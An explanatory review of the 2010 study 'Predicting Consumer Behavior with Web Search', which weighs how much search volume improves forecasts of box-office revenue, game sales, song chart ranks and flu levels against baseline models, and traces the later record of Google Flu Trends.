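# "Predicting Consumer Behavior with Web Search" (Goel, Hofman, Lahaie, Pennock and Watts, 2010)

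## What did the study ask, and how was it set up?

Sharad Goel, Jake Hofman, Sébastien Lahaie, David Pennock and Duncan Watts, all researchers at Yahoo, published "Predicting Consumer Behavior with Web Search" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They asked whether the number of searches for a new film, video game or song can forecast how well it will do days or weeks later, and how much search data adds to forecasts based on other public information. Search data predicted well on its own in all three markets, but the improvement it added ranged from almost nothing for films to a great deal for new video games. They made the same comparison for flu, because search engines already had a reputation for giving early warning of outbreaks.

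The raw material throughout is search volume, meaning the number of searches about a given title or subject in a given period.

### Searches as a signal of intention

People often look up a product before they buy it. *Forecasting new product diffusion using both patent citation and web search traffic*, a study of how new products spread, uses a standard model in which a purchase has five stages: the buyer notices a need, searches for information, weighs the alternatives, decides, and then acts on the experience afterwards. If enough people do this search on the web, the company that runs the search engine has a record of what they are considering buying, including many things they will never buy.

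The journalist John Battelle had already named that record in Battelle Media's *The Database of Intentions* (2003). He used the phrase for every search ever entered, every list of results and every path that users took from there. He thought that MSN, Google and Yahoo together held a massive share of it. Paid listings, the advertisements that appear beside search results, were selling very well, which suggested that the record had commercial value. But nobody had yet shown that it could forecast sales.

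It is hard to tell from a query what a person intends. Another 2003 post, from Battelle Media, quoted the computer scientist Andrei Broder, who would not assume that intent could be "inferred with any certitude" from what a person typed. When Broder surveyed users of a search site, nearly a quarter were looking for a particular website they already had in mind. But a forecaster does not need to interpret any single query correctly, as long as the total number of queries rises and falls with the number of people who intend to buy.

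### The present and the future

Most of the work before 2010 dealt with things that had already happened or were still happening, but had not been fully counted. The delay between an event and the publication of official figures, called the reporting lag, can be long. Doornik, an econometrician, gave the example of American gross domestic product. The government published its final figure for the first quarter of 2009 on 25 June, almost three months after the quarter ended. Estimating such a value before the official figure appears is called nowcasting.

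In *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, the Google economists Varian and Choi (2009) made the case for using searches this way. They pointed out that car sales figures for March come out halfway through April, while counts of car-related searches are available in March itself. They proposed to "lower the bar and just try to predict the present", and found that search data helped predict car sales, home sales, retail sales and travel.

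Goel and colleagues wanted to do something harder than earlier studies had, which was to use searches to predict what people would do in the future. A film that opens on Friday has no revenue on Wednesday, so a search made on Wednesday can help predict that revenue only if it carries information about what people are going to do. *Searching Choices*, a later article on search data and decisions, also separates predicting the future from measuring the present. It groups the 2010 paper with studies of actions that people may deliberate over for longer, and places work on flu and unemployment with studies of the present.

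The distinction also affects which other predictors search can be compared with. Anyone nowcasting unemployment usually has last month's figure, which is a strong guide to this month's, whereas a new film has no earlier box-office figures.

In a later version of *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, Choi and Varian credited Ettredge, Gerdes and Karuga (2005) with starting this kind of research. The three compared searches for six job-related terms with official US unemployment over 77 weeks and found that the two moved together. But when they added the previous month's unemployment to the model, the search terms were no longer statistically significant. They suspected that unemployment had varied too little over the period to allow a proper test.

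Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues studied flu on a far larger scale in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They tested each of 50 million common queries against the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness reported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and kept the 45 with the highest scores. On 42 weeks of held-out data, their estimates matched the CDC's figures very closely, one to two weeks before the CDC published them. Their method became Google Flu Trends.

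### The Yahoo flu study of 2008

CIDRAP News reported in *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity* (2008) that a study of flu searches on Yahoo was published online on 27 October 2008, about two weeks before Google unveiled its service. Pennock, who later co-authored the 2010 paper, worked on the Yahoo study.

In *Using Internet Searches for Influenza Surveillance* (2008), Polgreen, Chen and colleagues used Yahoo's search logs from March 2004 to May 2008. They counted daily US searches containing "flu" or "influenza", excluding any that also contained "bird", "avian" or "pandemic", since those probably concerned a different disease. A second count also excluded searches about vaccination, which mostly happens before the flu season. They divided each day's count by all US searches that day, so that the general growth of the web would not look like an epidemic, and averaged the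 results over each week.

They compared this series with two official ones. The first was the share of laboratory cultures that tested positive for flu, and the second was the number of deaths from pneumonia and flu in 122 cities. The model for cultures was a straight line:

c(t) = b₀ + b₁ · s(t − x) + b₂ · t + error

Here c(t) is the positive rate in week t, s(t − x) is the search fraction x weeks earlier, and the term in t allows for a slow drift over the years. They fitted the model eleven times, with x running from 0 to 10 weeks, and then did the same for deaths. To see which lag worked best they compared R², the share of the ups and downs in the official series that the fitted line accounts for. A selection of the results:

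| Age of the searches | R², positive cultures | R², deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same week | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 1 week | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 2 weeks | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 3 weeks | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 5 weeks | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10 weeks | 0.23 | 0.28 |

From this Polgreen and colleagues concluded that searches led positive cultures by one to three weeks and deaths by up to five.

Searches clearly lead deaths. The fit doubles as the lag increases from zero to five weeks, which makes sense because deaths tend to peak some weeks after cases do. The lead over cultures is much weaker. A one-week lag fits best, but it beats no lag by only half a percentage point, and the fit barely changes between zero and three weeks. This is still useful, because searches from three weeks ago are nearly as informative as this week's. It is not strong evidence that people search before the virus shows up in the laboratory, although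 the plotted series do show searches rising sharply first.

Even the best of these models leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and results varied considerably by region. At a lag of two weeks, R² ranged from 0.17 in the Mid-Atlantic states to 0.57 in the East South Central states. Polgreen and colleagues also acknowledged that four years is a short record for a disease that comes once a year, and that a news story or a celebrity's illness can prompt searches by people who aren't sick.

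The 2008 study's most important omission for later work was past flu levels. Its equation included only searches and a time trend. Flu levels are similar from one week to the next, so a forecaster with only the latest laboratory report, and no search data, might have done as well or better. Whether this is so can't be determined from the 2008 study. Pennock and four colleagues took up that comparison two years later.

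### Accuracy compared with what?

The 2010 paper rests on a principle that earlier enthusiasts had mostly overlooked: a forecast should be judged by how much it improves on the alternative. Goel and colleagues illustrated this with the weather in Santa Fe, New Mexico. The city has about 300 sunny days a year, so a forecaster can reach a respectable-sounding accuracy of 82% by predicting sun every day, without knowing any meteorology.

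Goel (2009) made the same point in *What Can Search Predict?*, a blog post summarising the team's results, using the example of Cold Bay, Alaska. The sun comes out there ten days a year, so always forecasting cloud is 97% accurate. Goel also explained where the idea for the study came from. Flu searches and flu levels had a correlation of around 0.95, but Goel's first reaction was that simple statistical models without search data did about as well, and often better.

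The paper's measure of accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, or how closely the two sets of numbers move together. A value of 1 means they lie on a perfect straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation between them. (For a straight-line model judged on the same data that produced it, R² is the square of this number, so the best culture model of 2008 had a correlation of about 0.69.) Two things can be highly correlated just because they happen at the same time of year. When Ginsberg and colleagues ranked queries by how well they tracked flu, "oscar nominations" came 81st, since film awards and flu both happen in winter.

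Measuring the value of search requires a baseline model, which is a simple forecast built from information other than search. For a film, that information might be the budget and the number of cinemas showing it. Where the quantity has a history, the obvious baseline is an autoregressive model, which forecasts a quantity from its own earlier values. For example, it might forecast this week's flu level as a multiple of last week's, plus a constant. A combined model uses both the baseline information and search volume. The value of search is how much more accurate the combined model is than the baseline. Search volume can predict well on its own and still add nothing to the baseline.

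### Films, games and songs

Goel and colleagues assembled three samples, each with its own outcome to predict:

- 119 films released in the United States between October 2008 and September 2009, with their box-office revenue on the opening weekend
- 106 video games, with their sales in the first month
- 307 songs from the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, with their weekly rank

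The samples contain products that reached the market, and the songs were all hits. A good result for songs would therefore show that search data can help rank hits, but it would be little evidence that search data can pick out a hit from the thousands of songs that never chart.

It was hard to decide which searches referred to which title. Polgreen and colleagues had been able to use a short list of words, because nearly everybody who is worried about flu types "flu". But people shorten film titles, misspell them, or type the name of a character instead. So the Yahoo team counted a query as a search for a film if the first page of results included a link to the film's entry on IMDb, the large online film database. For games they did the same with links to three gaming websites. For songs they used searches on Yahoo! Music and looked for the words of the title. This rule is cruder, but it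 works on a music site, where somebody who types "halo" probably wants a song, even though the same query on a general search engine may well be for the video game.

A known flaw of the results-page rule is that it can count unrelated searches. For example, "transformers" is the short name of a film, but it also refers to a line of toys and to the electrical equipment on utility poles. If a link to the film appears on the first page of results, every search for the word counts towards the film. Goel and colleagues judged this tolerable, and there is a fair argument for their view. Unrelated searches add noise to the count, which usually makes its predictions worse, so these mistakes should tend to make search look less useful than it is.

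The rule also has the advantage of ignoring how the film performed. Because it relies on a link to IMDb, a query can't be included just because it happened to track the film's performance. Ginsberg and colleagues chose their queries because those queries had tracked flu in the past, which is how "high school basketball" got into their top 100, though not into the final 45.

### The tests

The team tested its models out of sample, meaning only on data not used to fit them, because a model almost always performs better on the data it was fitted to than on new data.

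For films and games, the study used leave-one-out prediction. With the 119 films, for example, it fit the model to 118, predicted the revenue of the one left out, and repeated this for every film. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual revenues. Leaving out one film at a time makes good use of a small sample, since no film has to be kept permanently in a test set.

However, this test differs somewhat from forecasting. When the missing film is from October 2008, most of the films the model learned from came out later, so no studio could have used them at the time. This probably matters little if the link between searches and ticket sales held steady over the year, but this is an assumption.

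Songs needed different treatment because a song stays on the chart for weeks, and its rank in one week strongly predicts its rank in the next. A model fitted to the following week's chart would therefore have an unfair advantage. Goel and colleagues made 13 weekly forecasts in order and fitted the model for each one only to the three months before it, since a record company would also have had only past data to work with.

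## How much did search improve forecasts of films, games and songs?

The Yahoo team began with models that used nothing but searches. For films and games they fitted a straight line to logarithms:

log(revenue) = β₀ + β₁ · log(search volume) + error

For games, first-month sales replace revenue. Fitting the model gives the values of β₀ and β₁. The model uses logarithms because opening-weekend revenue ranges from hundreds of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions, and without them a few blockbusters would largely determine the fitted line.

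If β₀ were 3 and β₁ were 0.9 (invented numbers), with logarithms to base 10, a film with 10,000 searches would have a log search volume of 4 and a predicted log revenue of 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6, or about $4 million. A film with 100,000 searches would have a predicted log revenue of 7.5, or about $32 million. Multiplying searches by ten multiplies predicted revenue by about eight, however many searches the film starts with. Errors in log revenue also correspond to ratios, so an error of 0.3 means the film earned about twice or half the predicted amount.

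Songs have a chart position instead of a revenue figure, so the team used ranks on both sides:

chart rank(t + 1) = β₀ + β₁ · search rank(t) + β₂ · search rank(t − 1) + error

Here search rank(t) is the song's position in week t when songs are ranked by number of searches. Including two weeks of searches helps the model distinguish rising songs from fading ones. A song that is tenth in searches this week is probably rising if it was fortieth last week, and fading if it was second.

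With searches alone, the correlation between forecasts and actual outcomes was 0.85 for films, 0.76 for games and 0.56 for songs. For films, it was still 0.75 when the model used searches from four weeks before release. According to BBC News' *web searches predict the future*, heavy searching was a good sign of success up to six weeks ahead.

These three correlations depend partly on how widely outcomes are spread, so they don't rank how well search works in each market. Putting a hundred hit songs in order is much harder than telling a blockbuster from an art-house release. The team also used a cruder rule to match queries to songs, which may have lowered the correlation for songs. Another possible reason is that many people who look up a song have already heard it and just want the words. Early searches for a film probably come from people thinking about going, since nobody can watch it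 before it opens.

### Adding the other information

The team then added search volume to a baseline model for each market. The film baseline used the production budget, the number of screens on which the film opened, and its price on the Hollywood Stock Exchange (HSX), an online market where people trade shares in films with play money. For games the team used critics' ratings, and for sequels they added the revenue of the previous game in the series. The baseline for songs was an earlier chart rank. These are the correlations:

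| Market | Baseline information | Baseline | Search alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Budget, screens, HSX price | 0.94 | 0.85 | about 0.94 |
| Games that are not sequels | Critics' rating | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Games that are sequels | Critics' rating, predecessor's revenue | 0.80 | – | 0.83 |
| Songs | Earlier chart rank | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

Search data correlated most strongly with outcomes for films, but it improved film forecasts the least. The big gains were for new games and songs. Hofman told BBC News that search matters most where there is little good outside information, as with games that aren't sequels. He is surely right, but this also means that each gain in the table depends on how good a baseline the team could find.

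### New games and sequels

The baseline for new games is weak because it contains almost no information about the size of the audience. Critics' ratings measure how good a game is, not how many people have heard of it or might want it. The team had no public figures for development budgets or for how many copies publishers were supplying to shops.

For game sequels, the baseline model uses the predecessor's revenue and has a correlation of 0.80, the same as the combined model achieves for new games. Searches may therefore show how many people are interested in a new game, roughly as past sales do for a sequel.

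The gain therefore depends on who is forecasting. A publisher knows its own budget, advertising plans and how many copies it is shipping, so it would probably gain less from search data than the table shows. An outside investor or a rival company is closer to the position the Yahoo team tested.

The gain for new games is very unlikely to be luck, because the 95% confidence intervals for the baseline and combined models' correlations don't overlap. Of the 106 games, 38 were sequels and 68 were new. For the new games, a standard approximation for the uncertainty in a correlation (Fisher's transformation) gives an interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 for the baseline and 0.7 to 0.9 for the combined model.

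The sequels are another matter. With 38 games, the same approximation gives:

- baseline, 0.80: from about 0.65 to 0.89
- combined model, 0.83: from about 0.69 to 0.91

These intervals overlap almost entirely. Comparing them somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both models forecast the same 38 games and will tend to go wrong on the same ones. If the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.95, the gain of 0.03 would be about as large as its standard error, and its interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.09. That correlation is an assumption, but it is plausible for two models that share most of their information. The data are therefore consistent with search making forecasts for sequels slightly worse, and also with search improving them enough to be useful to a publisher. A much larger sample would be needed to distinguish between these possibilities.

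### Songs

For songs, searches were a worse guide than the earlier chart, but the two together were much better than either alone. Going by the squares of the correlations, the chart accounts for roughly 49% of the variation, searches for 31%, and the combined model for 76%. The combined figure is nearly the sum of the other two, which suggests that the chart and the searches contained largely different information.

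Some of the improvement in the song forecasts may have come from the search data being newer than the baseline's data, rather than from anything special about searching. A song can move a long way on the chart in a week or two, and songs that fall quickly from the top are particularly hard to forecast. A model based only on a song's recent position at number two will forecast another good week, and almost any up-to-date measure of interest could help correct that. A record company could test this explanation by adding this week's sales and airplay figures to the baseline before adding search data.

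Search data is still useful to a forecaster who has only the published chart, because it is more recent. But search has the same advantage in nowcasting, and this advantage isn't good evidence that searches reveal what people are about to do.

The press coverage mostly missed the combined result. Reuters' *Will your new film be a hit?* (2010) presents songs as the case where search counts worked least well, and quotes Goel as saying that chart listings did as well as searches, or better, at predicting whether a song would stay at the top. That is true when each is used alone, but a forecast can use both.

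### From "modest" to "dramatic"

The team's account of the results changed before publication. In the November 2009 blog post, ten months before the paper came out, Goel wrote that baseline models often did better than search, that combining the two generally led to "modest improvements", and that adding search "does not dramatically boost performance". The published abstract describes the boost as ranging "from modest to dramatic".

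The stronger word may have come from separating new games from sequels, since the post treats video games as a single group. The published figures support that word for new games, where the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.80, and arguably for songs, but not for sequels. For films, even "modest" overstates the improvement.

Goel also suggested in the post that search may be useful mainly because it is general, cheap and immediate, rather than because it is better than other methods. The table supports this quite well. The team had to find a different baseline for each market and couldn't find a good one for new games, but search volume was available for every market.

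### The same test for prediction markets

Three of the five researchers ran the same kind of comparison on prediction markets, another fashionable forecasting method. In these markets, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. The day before the 2008 US presidential election, for example, a contract that paid $1 if Barack Obama won cost $0.92, which implied a 92% chance. In theory, such forecasts should be very hard to improve on, because anyone with a better method could make money by trading on it until the price matched their own forecast.

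Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, accepted that markets usually come first and asked by how much. They started with American professional football, using more than 7,000 games. Against the Las Vegas betting market they set a model with three parameters:

probability that the home team wins = b + (R_A − R_B) / 2

Here b is 0.58, the share of games that home teams have won historically. R_A is the share of its last 16 games that the home team won, and R_B is the same share for the visiting team. If the home team won 12 of its last 16 and the visitors won 8, the model gives 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50) / 2, or about a 70% chance of a home win. It leaves out everything else, including injuries and the weather.

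To compare the methods in points, the researchers converted these probabilities into predicted winning margins. The market's typical error was 13.3 points, and the simple model's was 0.4 points larger, a difference of 3%. The average forecast from an online contest for football enthusiasts was 1% worse than the market's. A poll of people recruited online, who were paid three cents per prediction whether or not they were right, also came close to the market when asked to estimate each team's chance of winning. For nearly 20,000 baseball games, the market and the equivalent simple model had the same error to two decimal places.

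In *Prediction Without Markets*, a blog post about the research, Goel (2010) called the habit of looking only at who comes first the "Gold Medal Syndrome". For example, when Usain Bolt won the 2008 Olympic 100 metres, he finished 340 milliseconds ahead of the man who came eighth, whom hardly anyone can name.

The 3% figure somewhat understates the market's advantage, though. A method that uses no information about the teams, and gives every home side the same chance of winning, has an error of 14.5 points. Football is so hard to predict that the best method reduced this by only 1.2 points. The simple model reduced it by 0.8 points, which is impressive for three parameters but only about two thirds of the best improvement.

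Whether a small advantage matters depends on what the forecast is for. Goel and colleagues acknowledged that it can be worth a lot to somebody who bets on thousands of games, but doubted that a few percentage points would often change a decision in business or politics. Midas Oracle's *Truth in Advertising*, a practitioner's review, welcomed this and argued that a slightly better forecast has no benefit if it leads to the same decision. Likewise, if adding search data to a sequel's forecast doesn't change how many copies the publisher prints, it makes no difference whether the correlation is 0.80 or 0.83.

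### What was already in the film baseline?

The prediction-market research also covered films, and it helps to explain why search added so little to the film baseline. The researchers took 97 films released between September 2008 and September 2009, nearly the same period as in the search paper. They compared the HSX price on the day before release with a model that used only the number of screens and the number of Yahoo searches in the week before opening. The errors are in natural logarithms, so they translate into ratios:

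| Method | Typical error (log scale) | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| HSX price | 0.65 | a factor of 1.9 |
| Screens and searches | 0.69 | a factor of 2.0 |
| Average of all films | 1.90 | a factor of 6.7 |

The paper describes the first two as off by about 65% and 69%, but errors on a log scale approximate percentages only when they are small. If the HSX forecast for an opening is $20 million, a typical miss means the film actually earns about $10 million or $38 million. The correlation can still be high because some films earn a thousand times as much as others, so a method can rank them almost correctly and be wrong about a particular film by a factor of two.

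In football, the simple model captured two thirds of the possible improvement over knowing nothing. For films, the number of screens and search volume together captured 97% of the market's improvement. The film result is much stronger evidence that something simpler can replace a market.

These errors also imply approximate correlations. The error from always guessing the average is close to the standard deviation of log revenue, so HSX accounts for about 1 − (0.65 / 1.90)², or 88%, of the variation. The square root of that share gives a correlation of about 0.94. The same calculation for screens and searches gives 0.93.

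But the search paper's whole film baseline, which combines budget, screens and HSX, also has a correlation of 0.94. Pennock, then at the NEC Research Institute, had earlier told Discover for *shares of julia roberts closing up nine points* that HSX prices had a 94% correlation with box-office earnings. The samples differ and the conversion is rough, but budget and screens seem to have added little to the HSX price in the baseline, as one would expect if the traders already knew both. The prediction-market paper doesn't show how much HSX adds to budget and screens, because it doesn't include a model with those two alone.

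Mckenzie (2013), in *Predicting box office with and without markets*, examined 141 films from 2007 and found that HSX prices were accurate overall but too high for small films and too low for big ones. A regression can remove most of an error like this by giving the price a steeper slope, which would leave little for search data to correct.

"Predicting Consumer Behavior with Web Search" tests whether search improves on a baseline that includes HSX, while the other paper tests HSX against an inexpensive alternative that includes search. Both found that the source being tested added little, which makes sense if film fans' trades and their searches for film titles reflect much the same public interest. In that case, whichever source a forecaster adds second will contribute little new information.

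The film result shows only that searches are of little use to a forecaster who already has a price from a busy market of enthusiasts. Most products have no such market.

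## Was the paper right about flu and nowcasting?

Flu, unlike a new film, has past figures, so a forecaster can project the CDC's latest numbers forward without any search data. Goel and colleagues compared such a projection with Google Flu Trends and called the usefulness of search, relative to the simple model, "modest". They were right that Google's service was a poor substitute for official data, but search data are more useful when added to the official figures. In most later flu tests, adding them cut the error by roughly 15% to 30%.

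### How Google Flu Trends worked

The CDC's figures came out one to two weeks late, and flu can spread a long way in that time. Google could count searches within about a day. A health department that learned of a sharp rise in flu a week or two sooner could investigate the cause and arrange extra vaccine.

Google's model had a single input, the share of a region's searches that matched one of the 45 selected queries:

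logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q) + error

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness and Q is the share of searches. The logit of P is log(P / (1 − P)), a scale that keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%. Ginsberg and colleagues fitted one line for all nine regions of the country, using 128 weeks of data from each. In early February 2008 the model showed flu rising sharply in the Mid-Atlantic states, and by 3 March it showed that the peak had passed. The CDC's figures later confirmed both.

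Like the equation in the 2008 Yahoo study, this one has no term for past flu levels. Google's estimate for this week would be the same whether last week's official figure was 2% or 6%. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that a drug recall or a panic among healthy people could cause a false alarm. The equation has no way to correct such an error once the official figures come in.

### The autoregressive model

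The 2010 paper compared Google's estimates with those of this model:

flu(t) = β₀ + β₁ · flu(t − 2) + β₂ · flu(t − 3) + error

Here flu(t) is the flu level in week t, so the newest figure in the model is two weeks old. The team also tried a version with a figure one week old. In the table, the unexplained share is 1 minus the square of the correlation.

| Model | Correlation with official flu levels | Unexplained variation |
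|---|---|---|
| Past levels, newest two weeks old | 0.86 | 26% |
| Google's search model | 0.94 | 12% |
| Past levels, newest one week old | 0.95 | 10% |

Search is clearly more accurate than two-week-old data for estimating current flu levels but slightly less accurate than one-week-old data, so its usefulness depends on the reporting lag. Doornik (2010), in *Improving the Timeliness of Data on Influenza-like Illnesses using Google Search Data*, gave the CDC's delay as two weeks. But Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, say the CDC reports each Friday on the week that ended the previous Saturday. On that schedule, someone estimating the current week's flu level on a Thursday has official data from two weeks earlier, but by Friday evening they have last week's, so waiting a day removes most of the advantage of search.

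### Where did the 0.94 come from?

The 0.94 figure isn't in Google's original paper. Ginsberg and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.90 across the nine regions for the weeks they used to fit the model, and 0.97 for the 42 weeks they held back.

A likelier source is the revised model that Google introduced in September 2009, along with recalculated estimates for earlier years. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues found that the revised estimates had a correlation of 0.942 with the CDC's figures from September 2003 to March 2009, compared with 0.906 for the original ones. Anyone who downloaded the series after the revision would have got the revised estimates. This is only an inference, and the original model could also be the source. Doornik calculated correlations of 0.92 and 0.98 for its national estimates in two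 successive periods, and combining those periods could give a correlation near 0.94.

On either explanation, Google had used most of the weeks behind the 0.94 to build its model, so the number is closer to a measure of fit than to a forecasting record. It probably makes search look better than it was, because hindsight improves the results of a three-parameter autoregressive model much less than those of a model whose inputs came from a pool of 50 million queries.

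### Is half the unexplained variation "modest"?

Taken at face value, the improvement from search in the two-week comparison looks more than modest. Search leaves 12% of the variation unexplained, compared with 26% for past flu levels, a reduction of more than half. The typical error, which is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variation, falls by about a third.

However, the conversion from correlations to errors works only if the forecasts have the right average and the right spread. The average squared error of any set of forecasts splits into three parts:

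average squared error = (average forecast − average outcome)² + (s_f − r · s_o)² + (1 − r²) · s_o²

Here r is the correlation, and s_f and s_o are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes. The squared correlation tells us only about the last part. The first two parts are zero when a forecaster fits a straight line by least squares and tests it on the same data. They stay small on later data if the relation holds steady, but can be very large if it doesn't.

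Correlation can be a badly misleading measure of accuracy here, as Google's original model shows. The model's typical error tripled during the swine flu pandemic of 2009, from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, but Cook and colleagues found that its correlation with official levels barely changed, from 0.906 before the pandemic to 0.912 during it. Its pandemic estimates were too low by 1.4 points on average, and that bias accounts for about 60% of the squared error.

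A second reason to distrust high correlations for flu is that flu levels change slowly, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate highly with them. The correlations of different forecasts then differ by only a few hundredths. One of Doornik's models, which used past flu levels and the calendar, accounted for 97% of the variation in flu levels. The same model, with the same errors, accounted for only 58% of the variation in week-to-week changes.

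The table also compares search alone with past levels alone, so it doesn't show what search adds to past levels. *The Future is Yesterday* (Goel, 2009), a blog post written a month after Google's paper appeared in *Nature*, reported that the two together did "slightly" better than past levels alone.

### Why Google Flu Trends went wrong

Google's flu estimates first failed within months of the launch paper. From March to August 2009, as swine flu arrived in the United States, their correlation with official levels was only 0.29. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia had made up almost half the search volume in the model, and people made fewer of them than the model implied. Google rebuilt the model with about 160 queries, most of them more directly about flu.

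The rebuilt model then overestimated flu. An analysis in *Science* in March 2014 showed that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and that they reached more than double the official level during the 2012–13 season. The analysis cited the 2010 paper for the claim that Google Flu Trends had never been much more accurate than a fairly simple projection from two-week-old CDC data. The paper's own correlations were more favourable to search at that lag, but by 2013 the service was doing worse than the claim implied, because even a projection from three-week-old CDC data was more accurate.

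The critics gave two main explanations. One was overfitting, which happens when a model picks up accidents of the data used to build it. Google had searched 50 million queries for those that best matched 1,152 data points, and with so many candidates, some will match by chance. The risk was greater because the data points were not independent, since they came from nine regions over the same four winters. A query that rises every winter could have passed Google's out-of-sample test, because the held-back season also peaked in winter. The swine flu outbreak, which began in spring, was the first real test of whether the model tracked flu or the time of year.

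The other explanation was that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Either change could lead somebody with a cough to search for flu treatments, which would raise the model's estimate even if no more people were ill. The critics found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. This suggests but doesn't prove that the changes caused the errors. The explanation fits two years of steady overestimation better than the usual one, a media panic in a single winter, and the model had not had this problem during earlier panics.

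### Adding search to official data

The *Science* analysis is famous for the failure, but it also contains good evidence that search is useful. These are the average errors, in percentage points of doctor visits, on data not used for fitting:

- Google Flu Trends alone: 0.486
- lagged official data, with an adjustment for the season: 0.311
- both combined, with a correction for Google's recent errors: 0.232

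Adding a signal that was nearly always too high cut the error of the official-data model by about a quarter. This is possible because a steady bias is easy to remove. Doornik had already shown a simple way to do it:

estimate(t) = flu(t − 2) + [G(t) − G(t − 2)]

G is Google's estimate. Suppose the official level two weeks ago was 3.0%, and Google's estimate has since risen from 4.0% to 4.5%. The formula gives 3.5%, so Google's initial one-point overestimate doesn't affect the result. In the 2008–09 season, the formula reduced the typical error of Google's original model from 0.62 to 0.38 percentage points.

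That was only slightly better than the 0.41 of Doornik's calendar model, which used no search data. But averaging the calendar model with a search-based forecast of this kind reduced its error by 21% to 29% in each of three periods, whether the latest official figure was one or two weeks old. These gains may be somewhat too large, because the average used Google's revised estimates, which came from a model Google had built partly on official data from the same periods.

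Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, set out to test the doubt that Goel and colleagues had raised. They assumed that official data were always just one week old, the case in which search had looked weakest. For each week from January 2010 to September 2013 they refitted an autoregressive model to the most recent weeks only, once with Google's estimates and once without. The gain depended on how many weeks they used:

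- with 4 weeks of data, search cut the average error by 52.7%
- with 16 weeks, by 21.3%
- with 32 weeks, by 16.0%

The 52.7% isn't a fair measure of what search can do, because nobody would choose to forecast flu from four data points. The other two figures are more informative, though even 32 weeks is too short for a model to learn the yearly cycle, and some of the benefit may have come from searches reflecting the time of year. They still suggest that search adds something worthwhile to one-week-old data. A forecast can be slightly less accurate than another and still contain information the other lacks, as song searches did when the team added them to the older chart.

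Katsikopoulos and colleagues reached a much less favourable verdict by comparing Google Flu Trends with the simplest possible model, which predicts that this week's flu level will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, when Google stopped publishing estimates, this model had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The CDC revises its figures after first publishing them, and a forecaster working in real time has only the first version. With first-release figures the gap narrowed, to 0.27 against 0.42, but the simple model was still clearly more accurate.

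This shows that Google Flu Trends was no better than last week's number. But Katsikopoulos and colleagues didn't test the two together, so their result isn't evidence against the combined models. They credited the rule's success largely to its simplicity. In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Castle agreed that forecasters should always test complex models against simple rules, but doubted that simplicity itself makes forecasts accurate and suggested that adaptability may matter more. Doornik's correction supports Castle's view. It leaves Google's complicated model unchanged and removes much of the error just by tying the model to the latest official figure.

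### The reply from economics

Varian and Choi answered the 2010 paper directly in the 2011 version of *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*. They accepted that search may not improve forecasts dramatically, but said they typically found gains that were "economically significant, if not dramatic". Their baselines were autoregressive models. The one for car sales, for example, used last month's sales and those of the same month a year earlier. These are their average out-of-sample errors:

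| Outcome | Baseline | With search | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of vehicles and parts | 6.34% | 5.66% | 11% smaller |
| The same, in the 2007–09 recession | 8.86% | 6.96% | 21% smaller |
| New unemployment claims | 3.37% | 3.68% | 9% larger |
| The same, in the recession | 3.98% | 3.44% | 14% smaller |
| Australian consumer confidence | 3.63% | 3.29% | 9% smaller |

Varian and Choi summed up the gains as 5% to 20%, but that range leaves out unemployment claims over the whole period, for which search data made the forecasts worse.

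They pointed out that search did better around turning points, when a series stops rising and starts to fall or the reverse. This makes sense, because an autoregressive model projects the recent past forward, which goes wrong when the trend reverses. A better forecast would also be most valuable then. But they had only four turning points, the gains ranged from 22% down to less than 1%, and they picked these periods after seeing the data.

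The choice of search categories raises a similar worry. For car sales, Varian and Choi found two useful categories by experimenting on the full set of data, so the data they used to test their forecasts had also helped them choose the categories. For consumer confidence, an automatic method picked searches about crime and justice. Varian and Choi couldn't explain this and acknowledged that the relation might not last. It may be real, but it could also be a coincidence like the one Google's flu researchers found between flu and searches for high school basketball, which have overlapping seasons.

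### Better models and worse data

After the failure of 2012–13, members of Google's flu team worked on a replacement. In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) let the effect of each query vary, instead of adding all the queries into one total, and then combined the result with past flu levels. Over five seasons, estimates based only on past flu levels had an average percentage error that ranged from 6.7% to 14.3%. Adding the old Google Flu Trends estimates lowered the range only a little, to 6.2% to 12.5%. Using the new search model instead lowered it to 5.0% to 8.6%. The benefit of search data therefore depends a good deal on how well the forecaster processes it.

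Mulc and Steele (2024), in *Compressing Search with Language Models*, went further and estimated flu levels without using past levels as an input. The two Google researchers used a small language model to turn each query into a list of 512 numbers, with similar lists for queries with similar meanings. They added up these lists, counting each query as many times as people had searched for it, and a neural network estimated the flu level from the total. This method avoids selecting a few dozen queries and handles misspellings such as "efluenza". They built the model on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on the 2022–23 season, where its average error was 5.5% and its correlation with official levels was 0.99.

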